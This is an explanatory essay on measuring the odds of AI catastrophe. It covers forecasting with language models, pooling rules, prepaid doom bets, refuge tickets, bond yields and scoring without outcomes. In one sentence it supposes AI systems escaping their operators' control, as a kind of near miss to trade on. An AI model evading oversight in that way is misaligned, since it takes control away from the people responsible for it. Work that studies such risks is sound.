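A thousand replays can't measure the smallest probabilities. An event with a true chance of 0.05% has a 61% chance of never occurring in them and so dropping out of the tail set. If it does occur, its measured probability is at least 0.1%, double the truth. Running more replays would fix this. A ten-year Micropolis replay takes about a tenth of a second, so a million replays of one paused city would take about 30 hours on a single processor core, and a one-in-100,000 event would occur in about ten of them. Human forecasters could answer the same questions from the same reports, which would test the people a sponsor is likely to ask about Event A.

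The error went the other way when the models forecast quantities. If forecasters set their 75th percentiles correctly, outcomes exceed them a quarter of the time. In FreeCiv, outcomes 150 turns ahead exceeded the models' 75th percentiles 55.8% of the time, because most quantities grew more than the models expected. On historical US measles data, outcomes 20 weeks ahead exceeded them 82.3% of the time. So a model may overstate the chance of Event A when asked a yes-or-no question, and understate the death toll when asked for a high percentile.

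Greater capability may not fix errors of that second kind. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) finds that more capable models detect growth more precisely and respond by raising their 90th percentiles. This helps when a quantity surges, but makes their forecasts worse in the more common cases where it doesn't. Scoring the same forecasts at only one conventional threshold hides this problem and makes the more capable models look better. The paper recommends scores that cover the whole upper tail.

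Lee and colleagues also tested conditional forecasts. In FreeCiv, they asked the models for a forecast, told them one true fact about the next 30 turns, such as that a civilisation would lose three cities, and asked again. When the fact mattered, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time, but by the wrong amount, so the new forecasts were no better on average. In the epidemic simulation, the models forecast how a vaccination campaign would change infections, and all 23 whose results counted beat a forecast that ignored the vaccine. Without vaccination, only 7 of 24 beat a standard set of epidemic equations that used the same report.

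### Combining forecasts from 0.01% to 10%

Suppose four forecasters give Event A probabilities of 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%. The mean is 2.8%, the median is 0.55%, and averaging the logarithms of the odds gives 0.32%. A regulator that halts a model's release when the probability reaches 0.5% would halt it if it used the mean or the median, but not if it used the log-odds average.

The choice of combining rule is linked to the choice of scoring rule. Let *G*(*p*) be the score that forecasters expect when they believe *p* and report it. Neyman studies a method called quasi-arithmetic pooling, which chooses the combined forecast *q* so that

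slope of *G* at *q* = average of the slopes of *G* at the individual forecasts

Under the Brier score, *G*(*p*) = −*p*(1 − *p*), whose slope is 2*p* − 1, so averaging the slopes is equivalent to averaging the probabilities. Under the log score, *G*(*p*) = *p* log *p* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*), whose slope is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the logarithm of the odds, so averaging the slopes is the same as averaging the log-odds.

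The combined forecast that matches the scoring rule beats the forecasters' average score by the same amount whether or not the event happens. Any other combined forecast scores lower in one of the two cases. The next table shows this for the four forecasters, using the log score on a $100 scale.

| Rule | Combined forecast | Gain over the forecasters' average score if Event A happens | Gain if it does not |
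|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.78% | $217.28 | $0.10 |
| Median | 0.55% | $55.35 | $2.36 |
| Log-odds average | 0.32% | $2.59 | $2.59 |

This guarantee doesn't make 0.32% the most accurate number. The mean scores about $2.50 less than 0.32% if there is no disaster and about $215 more if there is one, so its expected score is higher when the true probability is above about 1.1%. The best rule depends on why the forecasters disagree. If one of the four is right and the sponsor has no idea which, the probability is the mean, 2.8%. If all four have the same evidence and each misjudges it by a random factor, as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, the log-odds average is a better guess.

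If the forecasters hold different evidence, the combined forecast should often be more extreme than any average of their forecasts. Four doctors who each see one independent sign of a disease should together be more confident than any one of them. Forecasting researchers therefore often "extremize", which usually means multiplying the combined log-odds by a number above one. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) studies when this helps and includes a test on 44 superforecasters' forecasts of 123 events. Of those events, 23 occurred, so they were far more common than Event A.

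Extremizing a forecast of a rare event can raise or lower it, depending on the assumed base rate. Multiplying the four forecasters' combined log-odds by 1.5 lowers their forecast from 0.32% to 0.019%. This treats 50% as the starting point, so each forecaster's low probability counts as independent evidence against the event. If they had all started from a base rate of 0.1%, their combined 0.32% would be evidence that the risk is higher than usual, and multiplying its distance from that base rate in log-odds by 1.5 would give 0.58%. Since nobody agrees on a base rate for Event A, a sponsor has no good reason to extremize.

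The mean and the log-odds average are also sensitive to different forecasters. If the most worried forecaster doubles their answer to 20%, the mean rises from 2.8% to 5.3%, while the log-odds average rises only from 0.32% to 0.40%. If the least worried one drops from 0.01% to 0.0001%, the mean hardly changes, but the log-odds average falls to 0.10%. A single answer of zero makes the log-odds average zero, so a sponsor who uses it has to set a minimum answer, which then affects the result. The median stays the same when the highest or lowest answer changes in these ways, and in the 2022 tournament it improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasters. But with only four forecasters, the median is the ordinary mean of the middle two answers, 0.55%, and averaging their log-odds instead would give 0.32%.

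Taking the mean is riskier when forecasters predict death tolls instead of probabilities. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, finds that the errors in experts' forecasts of quantities seem to be very fat-tailed, and uses simulated data to show that averages from fat-tailed distributions may never converge, however many forecasts they include. A probability can't exceed 100%, so a mean of probabilities converges as the panel grows, although a few very high forecasts can still determine its value.

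No combining rule removes an error that all the forecasters share. If the wording of a question makes everyone answer ten times too high, the mean, the median and the log-odds average will all be about ten times too high. A sponsor should therefore test the wording before considering the formula. The sponsor should also choose the formula before seeing the answers, because for these four forecasters that choice alone changes the result almost ninefold.

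## Paying before the catastrophe: prepaid bets, refuge tickets and asset prices

Pools, contracts and scoring-rule markets pay people after the outcome, when a payment for correctly forecasting Event B has a payout weight of zero. A sponsor could instead give the forecaster something beforehand and take it back if the catastrophe doesn't come. Prepaid bets do this with cash. Refuge tickets gain value as people become more worried, so a holder can sell them while there is still time to spend the money. Some economists think ordinary bond prices already contain a forecast of this kind.

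### Prepaid bets

In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who fears that uncontrolled AI will soon end the world. Caplan gives the terms in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. If AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation. If it has, Yudkowsky owes nothing and will have had the use of the $100.

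Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface, and those people can confirm it, so nobody ever has to rule on whether an extinction happened. Under the terms, Caplan's heirs can collect if he dies, and Yudkowsky's main heir takes on the debt if they inherit more than $200.

Let *p* be the probability that AI ends the world before the deadline, and *r* the yearly return, after inflation, that money earns elsewhere. Over 13 years, each dollar invested elsewhere would grow to (1 + *r*)^13. The bet returns two dollars with probability 1 − *p*. The two are worth the same when

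2(1 − *p*) = (1 + *r*)^13

which gives a break-even probability of

*p* = 1 − (1 + *r*)^13/2

| Real return per year | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 5% | 6% |
| 5.5% | about 0% |

A sceptic expects to profit if their probability of catastrophe is below the break-even, and a pessimist expects to profit if theirs is above it. At a 2% return, Caplan's side of the bet makes sense whether someone believes the probability is 30% or one in a million. Caplan describes it as mainly a bet that real interest rates stay below 5.5%, because at that rate he could double his money without the bet.

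A sponsor could try to find the repayment at which a forecaster would switch sides. At a 2% return, the fair repayment on $100 is $129.36 for someone certain of survival and $130.67 for someone who sees a 1% chance of extinction. But someone certain of survival who can earn 2.1% would want $131.02. To distinguish a belief of 1% from zero, the sponsor would have to know the forecaster's real return to within about 0.08 percentage points a year. For a belief of 0.1%, the margin is 0.008 points, and hardly anyone knows their own discount rate that precisely.

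Interest matters less in a shorter bet. Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, reports paying $250 to Greg Colbourn, a supporter of the campaign group PauseAI, who will owe him $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world is still here on the same date in 2030. Over four years, slightly longer than this bet has to run, the break-even probability of the world ending is 46% at a 2% return and 39% at 5%. Such a bet can distinguish someone who believes the probability is 20% from someone who believes it is 60%, but not 0.1% from 1%, because people with either of those beliefs would take Caplan's side.

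Colbourn had already made a larger bet. In 2024 a donor who put the risk of extinction at about one in ten million a year gave €10,000 to PauseAI. In return, if Colbourn or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027, they must pay €20,000, adjusted for inflation, to the donor or a charity the donor chooses. The donor expected shares to return 5% a year after inflation, which would turn €10,000 into about €12,000 by then, so the bet was worth making if the chance of repayment was above 60%. A donor who put the risk of extinction by the end of 2027 at one in three could have accepted the same terms if they trusted Colbourn to pay.

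### Borrowing, default and unspent money

Someone who expects the world to end soon can also take out a long loan. Garett Jones, an economist writing at Econlib (2012), called the prepaid bet an "uninsurance policy" because it pays out if the disaster doesn't happen. Readers replied that long-term debt serves the same purpose and has a much larger market. One suggested a big mortgage on remote land, with the principal due at the end. Caplan says he has never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years, and argues that pessimists would do so if they took their own view seriously.

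Colbourn replies that banks looked at his small, irregular income and ignored his assets. He could borrow against cryptocurrency at about 10%, though the rate could change. At that rate, borrowing €10,000 would cost about €14,200 by the end of 2027, compared with €20,000 plus inflation under the bet. He accepted the worse terms mainly for publicity, because he wanted people to see him stake money on his view. A sponsor who inferred his probability of catastrophe from the terms alone would therefore overestimate it, because he was also paying for publicity.

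The sceptic gets nothing if the pessimist is dead, bankrupt or dishonest, so a 1% chance of default affects the terms exactly as a 1% chance of extinction does. Jones guessed that a fair repayment after 12 years would be $2 per dollar with collateral and maybe $4 without it, equivalent to annual interest of 5.9% and 12.2%. In that guess, doubt about whether the pessimist will repay doubles the repayment, as a 50% chance of extinction would.

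Collateral reassures the sceptic but defeats the purpose of the bet for the pessimist, who gains only from money spent before the catastrophe. A pessimist who receives $100 but locks up $200 as security has less to spend than if they had never bet. Colbourn considered pledging a house, but had heard that a court probably wouldn't enforce the contract.

He also answers the point about unspent money by saying that he isn't trying to enjoy himself. He thinks €10,000 given to PauseAI in 2024 does far more good than €19,000 given at the end of 2027, and he expects his investments to more than double if humanity survives. Both beliefs would make the bet attractive to him at a lower probability of extinction than the formula implies, so a sponsor would have to measure them too. Another proposal would make the repayment due a year after the deadline, so that the pessimist can spend everything first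 and then earn it back. That amounts to an unsecured loan, and the sceptic would price it as one.

Prepaid bets also can't distinguish Event B from other ways humanity could end. Caplan writes that he would have offered the same odds on the end of the world from any cause, because he couldn't collect whatever the cause. Under the terms of their bet, Yudkowsky would owe $200 even if an asteroid killed everyone in 2029.

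### Refuge tickets

Robin Hanson, who designed the scoring-rule market, looked for something people could trade now that would keep its value until shortly before the catastrophe. In *Refuge Markets*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he imagined a shelter hidden in a mine, with years of food and power. It would house 40 skilled hunter-gatherers, 10 technicians and 30 amateurs, and open every six months for supplies and new people. A refuge ticket would give its holder one of the amateur places for a given period. The operator would auction tickets years ahead, and people would trade them in a subsidised market.

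Someone who thinks others underrate the danger in 2034 can buy refuge tickets for that year while they are cheap. If signs of danger build up, other people will want the tickets, and the holder can sell at a profit while there are still things to buy with the money. This solves the payment problem only if other people become worried before the disaster. If it comes without warning, the holder gets at most a place in a mine refuge.

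A ticket's price also depends on interest rates and on how rich people are. In a later post, *Compare Refuge, Resort*, Hanson removes these effects by pairing each refuge with a resort, an idea he had suggested in the first post. The resort might be a cheap hotel near an airport, with the refuge dug underneath it. He estimates that a $2 million shelter could keep 36 people alive for four years, or just under $14,000 per person per year. A resort ticket buys an equally basic stay upstairs, without the protection. A subsidised dealer would exchange one ticket for the other, and the number of resort tickets needed to buy one refuge ticket would be the disaster indicator.

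A simple model shows why. Let *v* be what the stay is worth as accommodation, *s* the chance that a disaster during the stay makes the refuge save the holder's life, and *L* what that is worth to the holder in money. A resort ticket is worth *v* and a refuge ticket is worth *v* + *sL*. Waiting reduces both values by the same proportion, so the interest rate cancels:

refuge price / resort price = 1 + *sL*/*v*

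Suppose a week's stay is worth $500 and survival is worth $5 million. If the chance of a disaster is 1%, spread evenly over nine years, the chance in any one week is about 0.002%, and a refuge ticket is worth about 1.21 resort tickets. If the nine-year chance is 0.1%, it is worth about 1.02. The ticket ratio is far more sensitive to beliefs than a prepaid bet, whose value differs by only 1% between someone certain of survival and someone who believes the risk is 1%. But the ratio depends only on the combination *sL*/*v*, so a 1% risk would also give a ratio of 1.02 if people would pay only $500,000 to survive into a ruined world.

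Hanson also proposes conditional tickets, valid only if some event occurs first, such as the US and Russia breaking off diplomatic relations or a new geoengineering programme starting by a set date. If refuge tickets cost 1.3 resort tickets when conditional on the programme starting and 1.1 when conditional on it not starting, traders apparently think the programme adds to the danger, although the difference can also reflect the government's reasons for starting it. Ticket prices for refuges of different strengths would show how severe a disaster people expect. For AI, a sponsor could issue tickets valid only if some company trains a model above a stated size.

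Hanson lists several other influences on ticket prices, and has an answer to some of them.

| What else affects the price | Hanson's correction |
|---|---|
| Interest rates, general wealth, the local economy | Compare refuge tickets with resort tickets |
| The holder may not arrive in time | Sell several tickets per place, ranked by priority, and add up their prices |
| Staff may refuse valid tickets | None needed for policy advice, unless the chance of refusal depends on the policy |
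| The number of refuge places nearby | None |
| Different refuges and resorts give different ratios | None |

The correction for wealth is only partial. Richer people will probably pay more to survive, relative to what they pay for a cheap hotel, so the ratio could rise in a boom with no change in the risk. Hanson's answer on refused tickets works for comparing two policies, but it doesn't help a sponsor who wants the probability itself, because the premium for a refuge ticket falls by half if staff would turn away half of the holders. A commenter on the first post predicted that the people in power would confiscate the tickets as soon as a crisis began.

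The bigger difficulty is that shelters may not help in an AI catastrophe. Fox points out in *Bets on an Extreme Future* that shelter tickets are relevant only to disasters in which shelters work, ticket holders can reach one, and people still honour the tickets. An engineered pandemic might meet all three conditions, but a superintelligent system that had decided to kill everyone would presumably search shelters too. Hanson's 2007 case for refuges also applies only to disasters that some people are much better able to survive than others.

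A refuge ticket cannot pay out on Event B, because if the refuge saves the people inside it, humanity is not extinct. Someone who gave a 10% chance to extinction by superintelligence, and no chance to any other disaster, would therefore pay the same for a refuge as for a resort. The ratio of refuge to resort prices would instead reflect the perceived risk of nuclear wars, pandemics and near-extinctions of any cause.

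### Underestimates cost nothing until the end

Refuge tickets also do little to correct traders who underestimate extinction risk. Stuart Armstrong argues in *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* that people who strongly overestimate the risk, and act on it, gradually lose their money, while people who underestimate it lose nothing until the disaster happens. Even then, they suffer only if refuges honour their tickets and everyone outside fares worse. Armstrong thinks this matters more than nobody being left to collect, because people are so irrational about these risks to begin with.

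The market also takes money from traders who are right. In the example with a 1% risk, the fair premium for a refuge ticket is about $107 a week. Someone who paid it every week for nine years would spend $50,000 and, 99 times out of 100, get only many nights underground in return. If no catastrophe occurred in those nine years, careful forecasters would lose money along with alarmists, and their money would go to people who thought the risk was zero.

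Armstrong suggests trading on near misses, such as a large meteor passing between the Earth and the Moon, a conventional war involving nuclear powers, or the rate of nuclear and biotech accidents. People survive these events and they recur, so traders who overestimate or underestimate the risk soon lose money. The equivalent for AI might be incidents in which a system escapes its operators' control but does little harm.

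A near-miss market can't supply the chance that a near miss ends in extinction. Suppose traders learn to predict AI near misses perfectly, and there are five a year, or 45 over nine years. For Event B to have a 1% chance, each near miss would need about one chance in 4,500 of ending in extinction. Forty-five harmless near misses are consistent with that but also, by the usual 5% standard, with a 6.4% chance each time, in which case another 45 would very probably kill everyone. The market could show that incidents were becoming more common, but somebody would still have to guess how likely each one was to end in extinction.

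### Interest rates as a forecast

A prepaid bet is like any other loan in that the borrower repays it only if humanity survives. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that fear of extinction should therefore raise real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. People who doubt they will be alive in 20 years have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer higher rates. People who expect AI to make them rich also have less reason to save, so optimism should raise rates too.

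The simplest version of the argument is the Ramsey rule:

*r* = ρ + *g*/σ

*r* is the real interest rate, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, including for the chance that they won't be alive to see it. σ measures how willing people are to shift spending between now and later. With σ at 1 and ρ at 1%, growth of 1% a year implies an interest rate of 2%, and growth of 30% a year implies 31%. Chow and colleagues use 30% growth as their benchmark for AI that goes well. In an earlier forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low, and concluded that either such AI was unlikely in that period or markets were badly underestimating it.

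The next table shows how much an extinction risk should add to the interest rate, and how much extra growth would have the same effect if σ is 0.5.

| Chance of Event B before 2036 | Rise in the real interest rate (points a year) | Extra yearly growth with the same effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| 1% | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| 10% | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 8.0 | 4.0 |

Interest rates are therefore some evidence that investors don't expect a very high risk of extinction soon. The US ten-year real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022, which is hard to reconcile with investors as a group expecting a 50% chance of extinction within the decade. But rates can't be used to distinguish a 1% risk from none, because nobody can measure expected growth to within 0.06 points.

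Other influences on interest rates are much larger. Chow and colleagues compared real rates with professional forecasters' ten-year growth expectations across many countries. When they measured real rates using inflation-linked bonds, each extra percentage point of expected growth was associated with a rate about 0.6 points higher, as the theory predicts, but expected growth explained at most 27% of the variation in rates.

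Most evidence that mortality affects saving concerns individuals. When a new AIDS therapy raised life expectancy in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. Americans who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. The Cuban Missile Crisis is the closest thing to a test with a whole society at risk. Chow and colleagues cite a study of American, Canadian and Mexican share prices which concluded that investors saw very little risk of nuclear weapons being used. Investors may have judged the risk correctly, but they may also have seen no point in selling shares if nuclear war would make cash worthless too.

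A trader who thinks bond prices don't reflect the risk of Event B can bet on rising interest rates by selling long-term bonds short. As with refuge tickets, the trader profits only if other investors become worried before Event B happens. If they don't, the trader loses money before the catastrophe kills everyone.

### Bond yields after AI model releases

Changes in interest rates might be more informative than their level, because many other influences on rates don't change at the moment news about AI arrives. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) looked at US government bond yields around model releases from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. They began with releases in 2023 and 2024, and their July 2026 version covers 30 release dates from November 2022 to December 2025.

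Yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and were still lower about six weeks later. To test whether this was chance, Andrews and Farboodi reran the analysis thousands of times with random dates from the same years. With a window of 15 trading days on either side of each release, random dates rarely produced a change as large as the real one (*p* = 0.039, corrected for the number of bonds tested). A second test with weaker assumptions about release dates gave *p* = 0.08, and neither test gave a significant result with a 30-day window. Most of the fall came around the 17 releases after which the median Metaculus forecast date for general AI moved earlier.

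News of faster AI progress coincided with lower interest rates, the opposite of what Chow and colleagues' argument implies. In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, the average release lowered either expected growth by 0.049 points a year or the yearly chance of an "extreme outcome" by 0.098 points. An extreme outcome is anything that makes money irrelevant, whether extinction or unlimited abundance.

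The second figure is hard to take literally. A drop of 0.098 percentage points a year is about 0.9 points over nine years, so a single product launch would have lowered investors' forecast by nearly as much as the entire 1% that a sponsor wants to measure. All 30 releases together would have lowered the annual probability by 2.93 points, which is possible only if investors started with at least a 23% chance of an extreme outcome over nine years. Andrews and Farboodi also find these sizes surprising and call some of the model's assumptions implausible.

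Andrews and Farboodi then tested whether changing beliefs about extreme outcomes could alone explain the fall in yields. Because nobody values a bond payment after extinction, a higher chance of extinction cuts the price of every asset that pays on a given date by the same proportion, so the ratio between any two of those prices stays the same. They compared the prices of ordinary Treasury bonds with those of inflation-linked ones of the same maturity. The ratio rose for maturities of nine years or more, so something else must have changed, perhaps expected inflation.

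Extinction risk is hard to infer from financial prices because comparing two prices, the obvious way to remove the interest rate, also removes the extinction risk. Refuge tickets avoid this only because a place in a refuge, unlike one in a resort, is worth something in a disaster.

Economists have several explanations for the falling yields that don't involve extinction. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the abstract of a paper by Caleb Maresca. In his model, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the interest rate on safe assets falls to nearly zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain the mechanism by saying that AI shifts wealth toward owners of risky assets, and the people who buy safe bonds may end up poorer. Kung, Lustig and Paron, in The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, also doubt that the falling yields are bad news about growth. They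 propose that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. But Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in the cost of insuring against a US default.

Rates could also rise without any fear of extinction. In a model by Maresca (2025), households compete to build up wealth before powerful AI arrives, which pushes interest rates up well before any breakthrough. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields fell around the release of AI models that developers keep private and rose around the release of models that anyone can download. Some possible explanations of this pattern involve extinction risk, but just as many do not.

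### Shares in AI companies

Share prices are even harder to interpret. Chow and colleagues point out that extinction would make AI shares worthless, while success would make them valuable only if governments let the companies keep their profits. The company that builds the decisive system may not be publicly traded. Faster growth would also raise interest rates, which would lower the present value of future profits.

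*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), a theoretical paper that Chen had AI agents write from an outline, adds another reason to buy AI shares. Its model includes a small chance each year of a "singularity", a leap in AI productivity that raises total output by half but cuts the typical investor's consumption by a quarter. AI shares gain when that happens, so investors buy them as insurance and push up their price. With some probability the singularity instead kills everyone. The table gives some of Chen's results for the ratio of share price to yearly dividend, with the implied extinction risk over nine years.

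| Yearly chance of a singularity | Chance that it kills everyone | Extinction risk over nine years | AI shares | Other shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.1% | 20% | 0.2% | 10.2 | 9.7 |
| 0.8% | 0% | 0% | 21.2 | 12.3 |
| 1.0% | 20% | 1.8% | 20.5 | 12.0 |

In the bottom two rows, AI shares cost about 1.7 times as much as other shares relative to their dividends, even though the extinction risk is zero in one row and 1.8% in the other. Shareholders collect nothing if they die, so this ratio depends only on the chance of a singularity that people survive, which is 0.8% a year in both rows. The prices themselves are about 3% lower in the last row, but the same gap would appear without any extinction risk if investors discounted the future by an extra 0.2 percentage points a year.

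## Scoring forecasts when no outcome will settle them

Bond and share prices can't distinguish a 1% risk of extinction from none, and a payment for correctly predicting Event B would arrive too late. A sponsor can instead pay forecasters according to what other people forecast. The money arrives within days or months, so the payout weight, λ, is about 1 even for Event B. The approach also suits more ordinary questions. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) gives the example of a manager who wants to know whether the firm will go bankrupt next quarter. A bankrupt firm couldn't pay anyone for having predicted it. The paper reviews more than 25 such methods and concludes that the evidence is still too weak to recommend using them in science, policy or business.

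The main danger is that forecasters agree on a wrong forecast. Suppose the true chance of Event A is 0.1%, but the wording of the question leads every forecaster except Dana to believe it is 1%. In a scoring-rule market that settles on the outcome, with *b* at $1,000, she would expect to earn $6.74 by moving the forecast from 1% to 0.1%. The question for methods that score forecasts without an outcome is whether she would still gain by reporting what she believes.

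### Reciprocal scoring

The simplest method is reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021). The sponsor recruits people with strong forecasting records, divides them into two teams that can't communicate with each other, and asks everyone the same question. Each person's prize depends on how close their forecast is to the other team's median. If forecasters expect the other team to research the question carefully, their best strategy is to do the same.

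The paper's prize depends on squared distance, which is a poor choice for small probabilities. On a $100 scale, Dana would lose less than a cent by reporting 0.1% when the other team's median is 1%. A log version would pay in proportion to

*r* log *q* + (1 − *r*) log(1 − *q*)

where *q* is her report and *r* is the other team's median. This is the ordinary log score averaged over the two outcomes, with *r* as the probability of disaster. It would cost her $1.41, so reciprocal scoring fails the test, and the better version fails it by more. On the other hand, the sponsor never has to collect $691 from a forecaster after a disaster, because the payment doesn't depend on whether one happens.

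Honest research is also only one of several possible equilibria. Karger and colleagues imagine three people forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and all three win a prize if their answers match. Whichever of these answers they all give, nobody gains by changing theirs alone. For AI risk, the quick search would probably turn up the medians from the 2022 tournament, so a new panel could win its prizes by repeating those medians.

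The paper's remedy is to include at least one person who everyone knows will do the work. If everyone also expects careful researchers to reach the same answer, the careful answer becomes the only equilibrium. But careful researchers disagree about AI. The two sides of the institute's adversarial collaboration were still at 0.12% and 20% after extended discussion, so there is no single careful answer for forecasters to expect from each other.

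Private information is another problem, since a forecaster has no reason to use evidence that the other team won't have. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share what they know. If each person on a team of 50 has a 10% chance of finding a given article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. If the evidence is instead an unpublished safety test inside an AI company, and each person has a 1% chance of hearing about it, that chance rises to 61%. An employee who knows about the test would then score best by forecasting as if they didn't.

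Friends on opposite teams could also agree on their answers in advance. The paper suggests keeping team membership secret, monitoring how forecasters reason, and using more than two teams. To discourage laziness, it suggests a competition within each team, with outside judges rating the written reasoning.

### The 2021 experiments

Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online and 17 superforecasters. On 4 and 5 June 2021, they asked participants to forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including Covid cases in New York, the oil price and the temperature in Sydney, giving five percentiles for each. They randomly split the online participants into three groups. They told the Brier group that prizes would go to the forecasts closest to the truth, the reciprocal group that prizes would go to the forecasts closest to the superforecasters', and the control group that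 prizes would go to people drawn by lot. The table gives errors in standard deviations of the control group's errors.

| Group | People | Median error, central forecast | Median error, all five percentiles | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Brier | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Reciprocal | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

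On the main measure, the central forecast, the reciprocal and Brier groups did not differ significantly in accuracy (*p* = 0.40), and both beat the control group. On all five percentiles, the reciprocal group did worse than the Brier group (*p* = 0.03) but still better than the control group.

The second result is less worrying for tail forecasts than it sounds, because its measure rewards overconfidence. The measure adds up the squared distances between the true value and each percentile, so the best possible answer puts all five percentiles on the true value. The Brier group's median percentiles covered a narrower range than the reciprocal group's on eight of the ten questions and an equal range on the other two, so the Brier group may just have been bolder.

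The bigger limitation is that none of the ten questions was about a rare event, and all settled within four weeks. Lehmann also points out that the reciprocal group had to predict superforecasters' forecasts, not those of their peers. People who trust superforecasters more than themselves have a strong reason to look for the truth, but may have less reason to when predicting their peers' forecasts. Skilled forecasters might also be better at colluding than people recruited online.

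The closest evidence on rare events comes from a 2025 study by Atanasov and colleagues, which Lehmann describes. It tested proxy scoring, a related method that pays people for being close to a combination of everyone's forecasts. Proxy scoring made forecasts of low-probability events more accurate than no reward did, and about as accurate as Brier scoring did.

In the second experiment, Karger and colleagues used reciprocal scoring on a question that nobody could settle. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of Covid under each of 13 policies, such as mandating masks or closing schools. The teams never communicated, but they ranked the policies in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.83.

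The teams also forecast deaths without any new policy, and those forecasts could be compared with actual deaths. Their combined median for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, when the true figure was just under 379,000. For 2021 it was about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September. This is only one pandemic, and even good forecasters can be unlucky, but it shows how reciprocal scoring can reward a shared error. A forecaster who had correctly expected more than 317,000 deaths in 2021 would have earned a smaller prize because that forecast was far from the other team's.

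In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of the 19 forecasters who answered said they had always reported what they believed. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, and put the average difference between their reports and their beliefs at about 15%.

In their 2022 plan for tournaments on existential risk, Karger and colleagues call such measures a "silver standard" and say that they deserve trust only if they reduce noise or bias, or help predict real outcomes. They suggest "shadowing", which means asking each forecaster to predict both the event and the other team's median. This suits Event A well, because the forecast of the median earns a payment within days and the forecast of the event earns one in 2036. Someone like Dana can give 0.1% for the event and 1% for the median, and the sponsor would see that she disagrees with the group, which a single blended answer would hide.

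### Predicting other people in the 2022 tournament

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's report on the 2022 tournament, participants who predicted others' views more accurately tended to give lower probabilities of extinction.

The sceptics did better at predicting other people's opinions, but accuracy on the short-run questions, which were scored against real outcomes, had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-run risk. This counts against one reading of the sceptics' advantage, that predicting other people well takes the same skills as forecasting well and the lower estimates therefore deserve more weight.

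Another reading is that people assume others think as they do. Suppose a group's median is 1%, and a worried participant guesses that it is 10% while a sceptic guesses 0.01%. The worried participant is off by a factor of 10 and the sceptic by a factor of 100, but their errors in percentage points are 9 and 0.99. Under squared-error scoring, the worried participant's penalty is about 80 times larger. People with low estimates would then look like better judges of others even if they were worse. The later journal paper on the tournament reports that the participants most concerned about AI did overestimate other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk.

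Attention could also explain part of the result. According to Clancy (2024), *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, participants in the tournament first forecast alone, then debated in groups of their own type, then with the other type, and finally saw other groups' forecasts. People who read all of that material would predict their peers better whatever they believed about extinction.

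The choice between these readings has practical consequences. Clancy used the tournament's forecasts to ask whether faster science is worth the added danger from engineered pathogens. The experts' implied annual risk of extinction was 140 times the superforecasters'. With the experts' numbers, one version of his model implies that science should not be sped up if the future is worth more than 100 years of current welfare. With the superforecasters' numbers, the future would have to be worth far more for that conclusion to hold. He leans towards the superforecasters' numbers.

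### Self-resolving markets

Reciprocal scoring gives each forecaster one reference group, and the two groups learn nothing from each other. The self-resolving market designed by Srinivasan and colleagues lets people build on earlier forecasts. It works in four steps:

1. Traders arrive one at a time. Each sees every earlier forecast and replaces the latest one with their own.
2. After each forecast, the market ends with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last.
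3. The last *k* traders receive a flat fee.
4. Everyone else is paid as in a scoring-rule market, except that the final forecast takes the place of the outcome.

If a trader moves the forecast from *q*₀ to *q*₁ and the final forecast is *r*, the payment is

*b* × [*r* log(*q*₁/*q*₀) + (1 − *r*) log((1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀))]

With *b* at $1,000, a trader who moves Event A from 1% to 2% would receive these amounts:

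| Final forecast | Payment |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | −$9.45 |
| 1% | −$3.12 |
| 2% | +$3.91 |
| 3% | +$10.95 |

The trader gains if the final forecast is above about 1.44%. If the market settled on the outcome, the same trade would earn $693 after a disaster and lose $10.15 otherwise. The sponsor also pays less. In a market that starts at 0.1% and ends at 3%, the scored payments would total at most about $73, plus the flat fees. If every trader repeats the starting forecast, all but the last *k* earn nothing.

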